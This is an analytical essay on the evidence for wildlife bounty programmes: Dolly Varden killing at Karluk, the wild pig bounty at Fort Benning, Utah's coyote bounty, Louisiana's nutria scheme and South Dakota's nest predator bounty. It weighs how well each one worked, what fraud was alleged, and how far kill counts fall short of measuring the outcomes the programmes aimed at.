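If a fisheries agent had required whole fish and rejected every coho and rainbow trout, the government would have paid only for Dolly Varden. But inspecting the fish couldn't have tested the belief behind the bounty, which was that killing Dolly Varden would produce more salmon.

Karluk, on Kodiak Island, separates the two problems because it apparently had no bounty. Government employees at a weir, a fence across the river for counting salmon, killed Dolly Varden in their spare time. They got no extra pay for it, so they had no reason to pass off one fish as another. They used nets, traps and, for a few days each spring, dynamite. In the twelve years with surviving counts between 1922 and 1939, they killed 340,999 Dolly Varden, including 81,539 in 1937, but the salmon runs continued to decline.

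That doesn't prove the killing was useless, because the runs might have declined faster without it. Commercial fishing was another likely cause of the decline. In 1915 E. Lester Jones, the deputy commissioner of fisheries, pointed out that salmon had always had natural enemies and that the new strain on them was heavy commercial fishing. He wrote that people in the industry mostly blamed these enemies. He nevertheless recommended a bounty on eagles, and Alaska introduced one in 1917.

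People believed that Dolly Varden ate large numbers of young salmon before anyone had studied the question. In 1903, Cloudsley Rutter, a federal biologist, trapped 190 charr at the outlet of Karluk Lake. Most of their stomachs were empty, and none contained a young salmon. The only young sockeye he found were a few in charr from the hatchery's holding pens. He still wrote that complaints about the fish were "doubtless well founded, though above data do not so indicate".

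William Morton and Allan DeLacy finally examined the question on a large scale between 1939 and 1941. They collected charr from the lake, its streams, the river and the sea, and recognised two species, the Dolly Varden and the Arctic charr, that earlier observers had treated as one. Morton examined 5,975 stomachs and found young salmon in 42 of them, or 0.7%. Only ten contained young sockeye. Between 80 and 90% of the Dolly Varden swimming down the river in May and June had eaten nothing.

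The charr did eat salmon eggs. Morton found them in about a quarter of the Dolly Varden from the lake, but he didn't think this mattered. Salmon that spawn late dig up the eggs of earlier ones, and the loose eggs drift downstream, where they have little chance of hatching. Morton compared a pint of eggs from charr stomachs with a similar quantity drifting in the same stream. Embryos with visible eyes made up 17% of the eggs from the stomachs and 20% of the drifting eggs. The similarity suggested that charr were eating eggs that were already adrift. Some observers believed that Dolly Varden also dug eggs out of the gravel, but Morton never saw one do it.

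Charr may even have helped the salmon by eating other animals. Arctic charr ate many sticklebacks, small fish that compete with young sockeye. Charr also eat snails that carry a parasite capable of blinding young salmon, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game. Morton and DeLacy warned that removing charr from the Karluk on a large scale might reduce the salmon run.

Their study had a serious gap, and DeLacy urged caution about the results. They took no samples between October and March and few in early spring, when newly hatched sockeye (fry) leave the gravel and swim to the lake. DeLacy went to the lake in early April 1940 to fill the gap, but the winter had been mild and the fry had already gone. Years of killing charr might also have left fewer large ones than usual, or changed what the rest ate.

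Later biologists looked at the right time, and in April and May 1984 they found 2,490 sockeye fry in 128 charr stomachs from the upper Karluk River, an average of about 19 each. In May 1985 they found 4,879 in 485 stomachs, or about ten each. The average in May 1983 had been only about one. According to *Dolly Varden and Arctic Charr Predation*, the resulting view is that charr eat few young sockeye at most times and places but a substantial number at some. Results from elsewhere are similarly mixed. In *Feeding Habits of Dolly Varden Char (Salvelinus malma) at Afognak Lake, Alaska*, Polityka found very few young salmon in Dolly Varden from a nearby island and thought they were unlikely to be serious predators there.

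So the department's leaflet goes too far when it calls the theory behind the bounty "totally erroneous". The theory was badly exaggerated, and the canneries and the government acted on it for two decades without good evidence. Even the fry found in charr stomachs in 1984 don't show how many adult salmon the fishery lost to charr, because most fry die before they reach the sea (about 96% at Cultus Lake in British Columbia).

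Biologists at Cultus Lake tried a more direct test. Between 1935 and 1938 they netted nearly 14,000 predatory fish, and the survival rate of young sockeye roughly tripled. If the netting caused the improvement, the result supports removing predators in some lakes. It provides little evidence about Dolly Varden, because charr of all kinds made up only about 5% of the catch.

In Alaska, Hubbs's report and the stomach studies ended the bounty in 1941. The weir crew at Karluk did not set their traps in the river that year.

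## The wild pig bounty at Fort Benning, 2007 to 2008

Most bounty sponsors count only dead animals. Two exceptions are Louisiana's scheme for nutria, a large rodent, which also tracks damage, and the Columbia River's scheme for northern pikeminnow, a fish, which tracks the kill rate. At Fort Benning, a US Army training post in Georgia and Alabama, biologists from Auburn University were already studying the live population of wild pigs when the post began paying a bounty on them in June 2007. By the end of February 2008, hunters had reported killing 1,138 pigs. In one of the two areas the biologists surveyed, the estimated number of pigs had more than doubled. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) describes the scheme and the surveys.

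Wild pigs had lived at Fort Benning since the mid-twentieth century. They ate rare tortoises and toads, destroyed a rare wildflower and interfered with military training. The post's stated goal was to eradicate them.

### Tails, traps and free corn

The post paid $25 for each tail. In January 2008 it raised the payment to $40 after hunters complained about the price of fuel. Hunters handed in a form with each tail, giving the pig's sex, its approximate weight, and where and how it died.

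About 2,600 licensed hunters had access to the post. Participants in the scheme could use up to ten traps each across most of the post, which supplied traps, bagged corn and food waste from its canteens. They could also shoot pigs that came to the bait, and 60 hunters who had taken a safety course could do so at night.

The scheme cost $57,296 over the study period, or about $50 a pig. Bounties accounted for $35,950, bait for $16,346 and traps for $5,000.

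If the post paid for every reported pig, the bounty total implies that hunters handed in 638 tails at $25 in the first seven months and 500 at $40 in the next two. The higher payment may have made people hunt harder, but it wasn't the only change. The rules generally banned traps and bait during the deer season, and the post started handing out bait again in February. Some hunters may also have held tails back, hoping for a higher payment.

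### Counting the live pigs

The two survey areas each covered about 36 square kilometres and were about 8 kilometres apart. The biologists put out corn at 24 to 27 sites in each area and set up cameras that took a picture every three minutes for five to seven days. They surveyed the south area five times and the north area eight times between July 2007 and February 2008. The cameras took about 875,000 pictures, and about 26,000 of them showed pigs.

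About 40% of the pigs had no distinctive markings, so the biologists could not list every individual. Instead, they used a statistical model that estimated the number of pigs, including those the cameras missed, from how the number photographed at each site varied from day to day. For example, if a camera photographs six pigs on Monday and two on Tuesday, it has probably missed some on Tuesday.

| | South, first survey | South, last survey | North, first survey | North, last survey |
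|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre (95% confidence interval) | 1.52 (1.19–1.93) | 3.52 (3.01–4.12) | 1.58 (1.15–2.18) | 1.95 (1.49–2.54) |
| Pigs per family group | 4.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Young per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The increase in the south is too large to be sampling error. In the north the two intervals overlap, so the number of pigs there may not have changed. The figures for family groups are rougher, because the last survey in the north found only three groups.

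The south area would have held about 55 pigs at the first survey and 127 at the last, although hunters reported killing 78 there between the two. If those figures are right, about 150 pigs were born there or moved in. Going by the ratios in the first survey, only about 13 of the original 55 were adult females. To account for all 150, each would have needed 11 or 12 surviving young in about six months, which is hard to believe. Some pigs probably came from outside, or the first survey missed some, or hunters killed some of the 78 somewhere else.

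The increase in the south area also looks smaller when compared with earlier estimates. The density in the last survey was more than double that in the first, but only 28% above the 2006 estimate of 2.74 pigs per square kilometre. The estimates for 2004 and 2005 were 1.79 and 2.45.

### Why there were more pigs

A severe drought had probably reduced the number of pigs before the scheme began. An unusually large acorn crop in the autumn of 2007 then likely helped the population grow, independently of the bounty, because well-fed sows breed younger and have larger or more frequent litters.

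The post was also feeding the pigs. Holtfreter told Freakonomics in 2012 that participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of canteen waste, including steaks and dinner rolls. He said a hunter might find 15 or 20 pigs at the bait and shoot three or four. The rest went on eating and learned to run at the sound of tyres on gravel. If 1,000 pigs, his rough figure for the whole post, had shared all the bait, each would have had about 350 grams a day during the six months of baiting, a useful supplement in a drought but not a full diet.

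The north area, where the rules banned baiting, trapping and night hunting, is an imperfect test of the bait's effect. The south was mostly hardwood forest with plenty of oaks, and the north was mostly pine, so acorns would also have favoured the south. The biologists also put at least two tonnes of corn into the north area for their surveys, about half as much food per square kilometre as the hunters' bait averaged across the rest of the post. The number of young per female rose almost as much in the north as in the south, which suggests that the hunters' bait was not the main cause of the rise.

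Ditchkoff and colleagues also suggest that hunters preferred large males as trophies. Killing males does little to slow breeding, because one male can mate with many females. A preference for trophies is plausible, but the kill and survey figures aren't evidence of one. They report that adult males made up 45% of the pigs killed in the south area, but males of all ages also made up 45% (35 of 78), so the figure appears to count every male as an adult. Adult males outnumbered adult females by about two to one in the first survey and made up 45% of adults in the last, so hunters who shot adults at random would have killed at least as many males as these hunters did.

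Hunters could also go wherever pigs were easiest to find. Twenty-nine people killed pigs in the south area, while only seven killed the 12 reported in the north. This may be because the south had more pigs or looser rules. The bounty paid the same for each tail however hard the pig was to find, but eradication depends on people continuing to hunt where few pigs are left.

Both survey areas were part of the bounty scheme, so the study had no area without a bounty for comparison, and the first survey took place nearly two months after payments began. The surveys were designed for other research and covered only one autumn and winter. They showed that the bounty was not reducing the number of pigs, but pigs might have increased even faster without it. The claim that the bounty made things worse depends mainly on the free bait.

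### Paying for kills that would have happened anyway

Before the bounty, deer and pig hunters killed an average of 939 pigs a year at Fort Benning without payment. Hunters claimed the bounty on 1,138 pigs in about nine months, which is 199 more than the earlier average for a full year and 434 more than that average scaled to nine months. The real increase probably lies between these figures, because the nine months included the deer season, when many hunters would have been out anyway. If so, each additional pig cost the post between $132 and $288, not $50. The cost would be higher if some tails came from outside the post, and lower if hunters killed pigs they didn't claim for.

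Ditchkoff and colleagues also say that people often don't hunt any harder when they consider a bounty too low. Their evidence includes Bartel and Brunson's survey of coyote hunters, *Effects of Utah's Coyote Bounty Program on Harvester Behavior* (2003). Utah counties were paying roughly $20 for a pair of coyote ears shortly before the 2002 Winter Olympics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator-control programs come under fire in West*.

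Utah began a larger scheme in 2012 to protect young mule deer, paying $50 for each coyote killed. The state estimated that 3,000 to 4,800 of the 7,160 coyotes it paid for in the first year would not have been killed without the bounty, according to OutdoorHub's *Utah’s Coyote Bounty Program Ends First Year, $380,000 Distributed*. By that estimate, between a third and nearly three-fifths of the payments were for coyotes that would have been killed anyway, and each additional kill cost the state $75 to $119 in bounties.

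Payment counts alone do not settle the question. In its second year, Utah paid for 7,041 coyotes, slightly fewer than the 7,397 that licensed hunters and trappers had usually killed before the scheme (Utah Division of Wildlife Resources, 2014). But hunters and trappers did not claim the bounty on about 46% of the coyotes they killed, so the total kill may well have risen. In the year to June 2017, the state paid for 11,505 coyotes (Utah Division of Wildlife Resources, 2017). As with Victoria's fox scalps, the increase could reflect more hunting or more animals.

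Utah also provides better evidence than Fort Benning that hunters go where animals are easy to kill. Shivik (2015), in *Bounties and Bubbles*, found that only 13% of the coyotes came from the deer's summer range, where fawns are born. Many of the others came from deserts, where coyotes are easier to kill. Utah paid $50 per coyote, so it spent about $385 in bounties for every coyote killed on the summer range.

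The state also hired contractors to kill coyotes in chosen places. In the second year they killed 236 for $140,000, or $593 each. That looks expensive compared with a $50 bounty, but much less so compared with $385, especially if ordinary hunters would have killed some of those coyotes without payment. Utah has since begun paying $100 for coyotes killed in mule deer habitat, according to the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources (2025). The higher rate gives hunters a reason to go there, but also to lie about where a coyote died. The state now records the location of each kill in an app.

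### Did hunters buy tails from butchers?

Ditchkoff and colleagues do not report any hunters buying pigs' tails from butchers and selling them to the Army at a profit, though this happens in a popular version of the Fort Benning story. The claim seems to come from the 2012 Freakonomics Radio episode *The Cobra Effect*, whose summary says that bounty seekers in Delhi, Hanoi and Fort Benning all "came up with creative ways to maximize their payoff".

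The people interviewed in the episode were more cautious. Jason Daffin, who ran a meat-processing business near the post, said one person occasionally called to ask for tails that customers didn't want. Daffin refused. He also said some people wanted to take tails from domestic pigs. James Cureton, a taxidermist who also processed meat, said a friend with a pig farm had told him that people wanted to buy his pigs' tails. Cureton said a piglet cost $5 or $10, so a $40 bounty would have left a good profit.

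Neither man described a completed sale. Mark Thornton, a biologist in the office that received the tails, said he had no record of anyone handing in tails from elsewhere, and his colleague Gregory Brooks declined to comment.

Holtfreter's suspicions are more useful because he had read the hunters' forms. Some hunters reported killing 30 pigs within two weeks in places where he thought that was impossible, including a sandy hill used by tanks. The tails may have come from outside the post, but hunters could also have given false locations to keep rivals away from a good spot.

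| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People tried to get tails from a meat processor | Daffin's account of the calls he received | Alleged |
| Hunters bought tails and claimed the bounty on them | Local talk; no named buyer or seller | Rumoured |
| Hunters gave false locations | Holtfreter's reading of the forms | Alleged |

Daffin also alleged that some people killed pregnant sows and wanted to claim the bounty for the unborn piglets' tails. If the post had accepted these claims, it would have paid several times for one kill, but it would also have encouraged hunters to kill the pigs that mattered most for population growth.

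Pig tails were weak proof for the same reasons as Hanoi's rat tails, so the post depended on its forms to detect false claims. A lower payment would have removed much of the temptation to cheat. Guadalupe County in Texas later offered $5 a tail and asked for the landowner's contact details, according to Texas Standard's *What has four legs, ruins most anything it touches*. At $5 a tail, nobody could profit from buying piglets at the prices Cureton mentioned.

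The amount of fraud does not affect the camera surveys, because the biologists did not use the tails to estimate how many pigs were alive. The people running the scheme had a much less reliable figure. A February 2008 report in the Nevada Appeal put the post's population at 6,000 pigs, which would be about eight per square kilometre, more than twice the highest density in either survey area.

### Removing whole family groups

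Female pigs live with their young in family groups called sounders, which usually keep to their own territories. An ordinary trap shuts when the first pig touches the trigger, so it often catches only part of the group. The remaining pigs go on breeding and may avoid traps afterwards. In whole-group removal, trappers first use cameras to count the pigs in the group. They feed the pigs at an open trap until all of them go in together, then close the gate remotely.

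Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Shifting to sounders*, tried this on 27 square kilometres of public land in Alabama, where they had counted 65 pigs. They removed 96 pigs over two and a half years, and their cameras then recorded no family groups for the study's last seven months. In Fort Benning's south area, hunters reported killing 78 pigs in about seven months, but the number of pigs there still rose.

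The method worked partly because the land had a large river on two sides, which may have kept other pigs out. The trappers also had to keep going after they caught most of the pigs in 2015. They spent 131 nights monitoring traps that year and 410 nights in 2017, when few pigs were left.

In a larger experiment at the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear site in South Carolina, Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues compared whole-group removal with ordinary control (*Assessing whole-sounder removal versus traditional control for reducing invasive wild pig populations*, 2023). They randomly assigned five areas to each method. Forest Service staff carried out the whole-group removal. For ordinary control, contractors mostly used ordinary traps, with some shooting and hunting with dogs.

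After a year, average density had fallen by 53% in the whole-group areas, from 3.68 to 1.75 pigs per square kilometre. In the other areas it fell by 33%, but results varied so much that this could have been chance, and density more than doubled in one area. The experiment had no areas where pigs were left alone, so it is better evidence that whole-group removal works than that it beats ordinary trapping by any particular margin.

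It also showed that a kill count is a poor guide to how many pigs remain. In the first year, staff in the typical whole-group area removed 1.4 times as many pigs as had been there at the start, because others were born or moved in. Kilgo and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a fixed target such as killing 70% of the pigs each year. The share needed depends on how fast the pigs are breeding and when and where people kill them.

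Whole-group removal took 1,038 hours of work over two years, compared with 540 for ordinary control, and each trap cost $4,600 to $8,800. But staff removed about twice as many pigs with whole-group removal, so both methods averaged roughly 0.9 pigs an hour.

A bounty on tails gives a hunter little reason to wait for the whole group to enter a trap. Suppose nine pigs from a group of twelve are inside. At $40 a tail, closing the gate earns the hunter $360. Waiting for the other three could add $120, but it might take weeks, and another hunter could shoot the nine in the meantime.

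Fort Benning also tried whole-group removal between 2007 and 2010. Trappers removed every pig except two adult females from an area of 89 square kilometres, according to Lewis and colleagues. Ditchkoff seems to have described the same two pigs to Field & Stream (2015), saying that one had worn a GPS collar and the other an ear tag. Nobody ever trapped them, and within two years the area had 70 to 100 pigs again.

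## Tail bounties with spending limits in Louisiana and South Dakota

Louisiana and South Dakota both pay the public for tails, and both set a number they expect to buy each year. Louisiana pays for nutria, and every spring observers in a helicopter measure how much marsh the animals have damaged. South Dakota pays for raccoons, skunks and other animals that eat the eggs of pheasants and ducks. It counts the tails and the people who bring them in, but not the nests.

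### Nutria in the Louisiana marshes

The nutria is a South American rodent, the same species as England's coypu. Louisiana's population began in the 1930s with animals that escaped from fur farms or were released by farmers. Nutria eat marsh plants and often damage the roots. Tides and storms can then wash away the bare soil, turning the marsh into open water.

Louisiana's legislature created a 25-cent nutria bounty in 1958 but never funded it, and a market for the fur soon made it unnecessary. For about twenty years from 1962, trappers took more than a million nutria a year and nobody reported damage to wetlands, according to *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025* (Manuel, 2025), the state's annual report on the present bounty. Pelt prices fell sharply in the 1980s, and complaints about damaged marsh began in 1987. In 1999–2000 trappers took only 20,110 nutria. This suggests that heavy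 trapping protects the marsh, although the state flew no regular surveys during the years of heavy trapping, so some damage may have gone unnoticed.

The current bounty began in the 2002–03 season, funded under a federal wetlands law. Its goal is to reduce the damage significantly by removing 400,000 nutria a year.

### From a landowner's permission to a cheque

Louisiana first paid $4 a tail, then raised the payment to $5 in 2006–07 and $6 in 2019–20. To register, a hunter needs written permission from someone who owns or manages land in the coastal zone, a legal description of the property and a map of its boundaries. The season runs from 20 November to 31 March.

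The hunter takes the tails to a collection station, where a contractor counts them and the two agree on the number. The hunter then states how the nutria died, marks the place on a map and signs a voucher. State staff recount random batches. Afterwards the contractor dumps the tails in a waste pit while a site employee watches, so nobody can submit them again.

These checks are good at establishing how many tails the state has bought, but weaker at establishing where the nutria lived, because hunters mark the location on the map themselves. The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Coastwide Nutria Control Program Application Form* warns people hunting on state land that killing nutria outside the mapped areas may disqualify them, but enforcing this depends on someone catching them.

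The checks also can't show that a nutria is dead. According to the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Agents Arrest Man for Wildlife Violations in St. Mary Parish* (2023), state agents arrested a man from Patterson in February 2023 after he posted a video of himself hooking a nutria, cutting off its tail and letting it go. The agents found several more videos, including some of him teaching a child to do it, and seized his registration card for the bounty.

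Louisiana Radio Network reported that he did it to collect bounties. That is likely, but he was charged with cruelty and illegal hunting, not fraud, and the department did not mention whether he had claimed a bounty for any of the tails. The false claims are therefore only alleged, but the videos document the tail-cutting, and they are better evidence than historians have for Hanoi's tailless rats. The agents learned of the tail-cutting from a tip about a video, and a count at the collection station would not have revealed it.

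*Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (Manuel, 2026), an official presentation, lists fraud that is "difficult to manage" among the drawbacks of a bounty. It gives no examples, and neither it nor the annual report mentions a proven case.

Louisiana has no limit on what one person can earn. In 2024–25 the state paid $2,142,090 for 357,015 tails from 225 people. One of them handed in 63,118 tails, about 478 for every day of the season, and earned $378,708. That sounds like the work of a team, although Manuel doesn't explain it. The top two participants supplied about 30% of the tails, so a false claim by either could have cost the state far more than one by a typical hunter.

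### Measuring the damage from a helicopter

Each spring the helicopter flies 155 north-south lines, about 1.8 miles apart, across the marshes. An observer on each side watches a strip a quarter of a mile wide. When the observers see damage, the helicopter lands and they trace the edge of the site by GPS and rate how bad and how old the damage is. They also return to every damaged site from earlier surveys.

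The observers see about half a mile of marsh out of every 1.8 miles. To estimate the damage along the whole coast, the state multiplies the damaged acres they find by 3.75, which is close to the 3.6 that the spacing implies. The estimate is probably low, because small or faint patches are hard to see from the air.

The first survey of the whole coast, in 1998, gave an estimate of 89,850 acres. The figure rose to 102,585 in 1999 and was 79,444 in 2002, just before the payments began.

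| Season | Tails | Payment per tail | Total paid | Damaged acres the following spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 308,160 | $4 | $1.23 million | 82,080 |
| 2004–05 | 297,535 | $4 | $1.19 million | 53,475 |
| 2005–06 | 168,843 | $4 | $0.68 million | 55,755 |
| 2006–07 | 375,683 | $5 | $1.88 million | 34,665 |
| 2008–09 | 334,038 | $5 | $1.67 million | 20,333 |
| 2009–10 | 445,963 | $5 | $2.23 million | 8,475 |
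| 2013–14 | 388,264 | $5 | $1.94 million | 4,181 |
| 2016–17 | 216,052 | $5 | $1.08 million | 5,866 |
| 2017–18 | 170,471 | $5 | $0.85 million | 16,424 |
| 2018–19 | 223,155 | $5 | $1.12 million | 14,652 |
| 2020–21 | 312,118 | $6 | $1.87 million | 8,436 |
| 2022–23 | 221,404 | $6 | $1.33 million | 4,737 |
| 2023–24 | 401,312 | $6 | $2.41 million | 5,547 |
| 2024–25 | 357,015 | $6 | $2.14 million | 3,854 |

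Over 23 seasons the state bought nearly 7.1 million tails for about $36 million. The annual report's total of $42.5 million is higher because it values every tail at $6, including those the state bought for $4 or $5. By April 2026 the state had paid for another 235,220 tails in the 2025–26 season.

### What else could explain the fall

The estimate of damaged marsh fell by 95% between 2003 and 2025. Some of that decline might have happened without a bounty, since damage had already dropped by 23% between 1999 and 2002, when trappers were taking fewer than 30,000 nutria a year. Manuel does not explain the earlier drop.

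Fur prices probably did not cause the later fall, because the fur market never recovered, and hunters threw away 99% of the carcasses in 2024–25. With the market still weak, most of the hunting probably depended on the bounty. Trappers took 24,683 nutria in the season before the payments began and 308,160 in the season after. Fort Benning, by contrast, paid for many pigs that hunters would have killed anyway.

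The changes in nutria damage after Hurricane Katrina fit the bounty better than they fit the storm drowning nutria. The damage estimate rose slightly after the hurricane struck in August 2005. The storm had also disrupted hunting, and hunters brought in little more than half the previous season's tails. Once they returned in large numbers, damage fell by 38% in a year.

The evidence from later seasons is mixed. Damage more than halved after the record harvest of 2009–10 and nearly tripled in 2018 after two poor harvests, but it was about 4,700 acres after two more poor harvests in 2021–22 and 2022–23. The recent estimates come from only about twenty sites, so one or two large patches could account for much of a sudden jump.

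Weather also affects the tail count. In the autumn of 2023, drought let salt water into the marshes, so nutria crowded along the banks where the water was still fresh, and sparse vegetation made them easier to see. Some crab fishermen also switched to nutria because crabs were scarce. The state paid a record $2.4 million that season, and damage the following spring was 17% higher than the year before.

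The bounty probably caused much of the fall in nutria damage between 2003 and 2010. Hunters killed hundreds of thousands more nutria than before, and some of the largest changes in damage followed large changes in the harvest. How much of the fall the bounty caused is unknown because Louisiana paid it along the whole coast, leaving no area for comparison.

### Marsh that drops out of the count

Damaged acreage measures marsh health much more directly than the number of tails collected, but it is still a proxy. It can fall because plants grow back or because the marsh disappears. In 2025 the observers found 1,028 damaged acres along their lines, 451 fewer than the year before, but no site had recovered completely. The total excludes another 128 acres that had turned into open water, so some of the decrease may reflect marsh loss rather than recovery.

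The same problem could have been larger in 2019, when the estimate fell by 1,772 acres while about 910 acres became open water. If the 910 acres include only what observers saw along their lines, the loss across the coast could have exceeded the whole reported improvement. The state records the conversions separately, so readers can at least see the problem.

Nutria can also move to places that the observers don't survey. About a third of the tails in 2024–25 came from swamp, salt marsh, farmland and developed land. The observers can't reliably identify nutria damage in swamp from the air, and Manuel expects more nutria to move there as the open marsh breaks up.

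The bounty pays the same for a tail wherever the nutria lived. Terrebonne Parish, a county on the central coast, had 93% of the damage found in 2025 but supplied less than 10% of the tails. Plaquemines Parish supplied 29% and had no recorded damage. Hunters may be going where nutria are easy to reach, as Utah's coyote hunters did. But heavy hunting may also be why Plaquemines had no recorded damage, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the money was badly spent. The state could test this by paying more for tails from Terrebonne for a few seasons, if it could stop people from bringing in tails from elsewhere.

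### Raccoon tails in South Dakota

South Dakota's Nest Predator Bounty Program began in April 2019 as part of Governor Kristi Noem's plan to increase the number of pheasants. The state had already offered three free live traps each to 5,500 people, according to the Wildlife Management Institute's *South Dakota's Nest Predator Program Reaches Its Goal Early* (2019). The program paid $10 for the tail of a raccoon, striped skunk, badger, opossum or red fox, up to $590 per household and $500,000 in all. The money came from hunting, fishing and trapping licences.

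In 2020, South Dakota began accepting animals that people had shot as well as trapped, but halved the payment to $5 a tail and the spending cap to $250,000, as AP's *Wildlife officials scale back nest-raider bounty program* reported. It later raised them back to $10 and $500,000.

South Dakota Searchlight reported in March 2026 that the programme had paid $3,295,480 for 342,743 animals so far. If every season except 2020 paid $10, those figures imply 26,390 tails in 2020. Counts have been published for some other seasons.

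| Season | Payment per tail | Cap | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 | $250,000 | About 26,390, worked out from the totals |
| 2021 | $10 | $500,000 | 53,642 |
| 2023 | $10 | $500,000 | 50,552 |
| 2025 | $10 | $500,000 | About 50,000 |
| 2019, 2022 and 2024 together | $10 | $500,000 a year | About 162,000, worked out from the totals |

People brought in about half as many tails at $5 as at $10, even though the rules had become looser. The pandemic may also have affected the 2020 season.

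South Dakota Game, Fish and Parks' *Nest Predator Bounty Program* limits claims to residents, who must hand in the whole tail with the bone and sign an affidavit that they killed the animal in the state during the season. The agency's rules for a separate coyote bounty, *Coyote Bounty Program Terms and Conditions 2026* (2026), also exclude any tail with cut marks at both ends, which makes it harder to claim several bounties by cutting up one tail.

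South Dakota Game, Fish and Parks' *2026 Youth Trapping Recruitment Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists only the affidavit as the department's way of dealing with fraud. A clerk can recognise a raccoon's tail but can't tell whether the raccoon died in a trap in May, under a car, or during the winter before the season opened. There are no known cases of proven fraud in South Dakota, but with so little checking, this reflects a lack of accusations more than it shows that the claims are honest. The household limit keeps the reward for cheating small. A family that filled its quota with roadkill would gain $590, while a dishonest claimant in Louisiana could gain hundreds of thousands of dollars.

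### Pheasants without a count

Noem credited the bounty with "leading to higher nest success" in a 2021 announcement published by Mitchell Now. Kevin Robling, the head of the state's wildlife department, was also confident it worked but admitted that the department had no "research design set up" to measure the number of pheasants. Pfankuch and Stegenga (2021) also report in *Despite data or evidence, state is 'confident'* that the state stopped its annual roadside count of young pheasants after 2019, the year the bounty began.

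In 2024 officials told lawmakers that they could not measure the bounty's effect without the annual counts. They also argued that restoring the counts would not be enough, because weather and other conditions affect pheasants too. That is a fair objection to a single statewide figure, but not to a comparison of trapped and untrapped areas in the same year, when the weather is similar.

A student at South Dakota State University had already made this kind of comparison in a 2011 master's thesis, which Robling gave to Pfankuch and Stegenga as evidence for predator control. The student found no difference in pheasant or duck nesting success between areas with and without predator removal. The student thought removal had helped in some places in some years, but that the money would be better spent elsewhere where habitat was good. The result is only a rough guide to the bounty's effects, because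 the trappers in that study mainly removed coyotes.

Robling's other source, a 2001 article in the *Wildlife Society Bulletin*, found that removing predators could help pheasants while the removal continued, but warned that other predators might replace those removed. The conservation group Pheasants Forever accepts that trapping can increase nesting success in small areas but considers it too expensive over large ones.

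The disagreement therefore depends largely on how concentrated the trapping is. In South Dakota Game, Fish and Parks' March *Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026), the department's commission claims only that removal can help locally "when implemented at high intensities during the nesting season". Fifty thousand animals a year is fewer than one per square mile across South Dakota. A family that trapped 59 raccoons on one farm might well protect the nests there, but the bounty pays the same for a raccoon from a suburb with no pheasants.

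Robert Whitmyre, a farmer and member of the commission, saw more pheasant broods on and near his land after the bounty began. He accepted that this was anecdotal. Counts from other farms, including some where nobody trapped, would help show whether the bounty contributed to the increase.

George Vandel, a retired state wildlife biologist, greatly overstated the case against bounties when he told South Dakota Searchlight that they "can't work, never will work". Louisiana's record makes that hard to accept as a general rule. His narrower argument, that South Dakota's bounty removes too few predators to increase the number of birds, is more plausible. Other opponents object to children killing animals for money, whatever the effect on pheasants. Ten people spoke against the bounty at the March 2026 commission meeting, and nobody spoke for it.

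### Getting young people to trap

South Dakota's officials also want to preserve trapping as a tradition, especially among the young. The department listed nesting success first among its goals for 2025, but for 2026 it listed recruiting young trappers first and nests last. A bounty can help recruit young trappers even if it doesn't save any pheasants.

There is more evidence on this aim. People under 18 made up 11% of participants in the first year and 29% in 2021. *SD nest predator bounty program sets record for youth participation in 2023* (2023) reports that the share reached 46% that year, when the state counted 2,481 participants. SDPB (2024), the state's public broadcaster, reported a second record year, with 2,237 participants and the share still at 46%.

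The percentages make the trend in youth participation look better than it was. They work out at about 800 young people in 2021, 1,140 in 2023 and 1,030 in 2024. The number therefore fell by about a tenth in 2024, which officials called a record year. The share of young people had risen since 2021 partly because the number of adults fell, from nearly 2,000 in 2021 to about 1,200 in 2024.

The department also pointed to a 17% increase in sales of licences to trap furbearing animals, reported by DRG News (2023). Some buyers may have wanted a licence only to claim the bounty, because most adults needed a hunting, fishing or furbearer licence to do so. Neither figure measures whether children keep trapping after the payments stop.

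In March 2026 the commission replaced the bounty with two new ones. It kept $200,000 for the same five animals but paid only residents under 18, and put the other $300,000 into a bounty on coyotes.

By 21 April the youth scheme was close to its limit of 20,000 tails, according to The Dakota Scout's *Tails and nest predator program changes* (2026). In 2025 young people had supplied nearly 30% of the 50,000 tails the state bought by early June, or about 15,000 (DRG News, 2025). More children may have been trapping, or they may have hurried to claim before the smaller budget ran out. The increase could also include tails that parents would have claimed for themselves a year earlier. The child must have killed the animal, but the only proof is a parent's signature. Nobody has reported false claims of this kind.

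### What the spending limits did

Even if South Dakota's bounty saved no nests, the cap limited the loss to roughly half a million dollars a year. Spending slightly exceeded the cap in 2021, when 53,642 tails at $10 each cost $536,420. Like Texas with its 1891 cap, the state still avoided open-ended debts.

The spending cap did not make each tail more useful to pheasants. South Dakota paid the same $10 for the first raccoon and the fifty-thousandth, and couldn't tell whether either had been near a nest. In 2020 it cut both the payment and the cap, and spent about $132,000. The cuts reduced the money wasted if the bounty was useless, but also the number of nests protected if it worked, and the state still didn't know whether it did.

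A spending cap can also end payments early. The money ran out on 29 June in 2023 and by 7 June in 2025, although the season was supposed to last until 1 July. The 2026 youth scheme had nearly reached its limit with more than two months of the season left. Anyone who waited to trap near active nests risked going unpaid.

Louisiana paid for all 445,963 tails in 2009–10 and all 401,312 in 2023–24, even though the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* describes the aim as a harvest of "up to" 400,000, which reads like a cap. Damage fell by more than half after the first season and rose after the second. The surveys let officials see that similar numbers of tails could have very different results.

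They also gave officials a reason to act, and the state raised the payment from $5 to $6 after damage jumped in 2018. Manuel credits the change with increasing the harvest, but it rose only 10% in the first season, and by 2021–22 hunters were bringing in fewer tails than before the raise.

South Dakota's legislators focused on spending. In early 2026 a Senate committee rejected a bill to end the bounty. The Joint Committee on Appropriations' *Letter of Intent Regarding Nest Predator Bounty Program Parameters* (2026) proposed a $250,000 spending limit, with payments only to children and for no more than 25 tails per child. It did not propose counting nests. According to South Dakota Searchlight, the committee never sent the letter because the commission had already acted.

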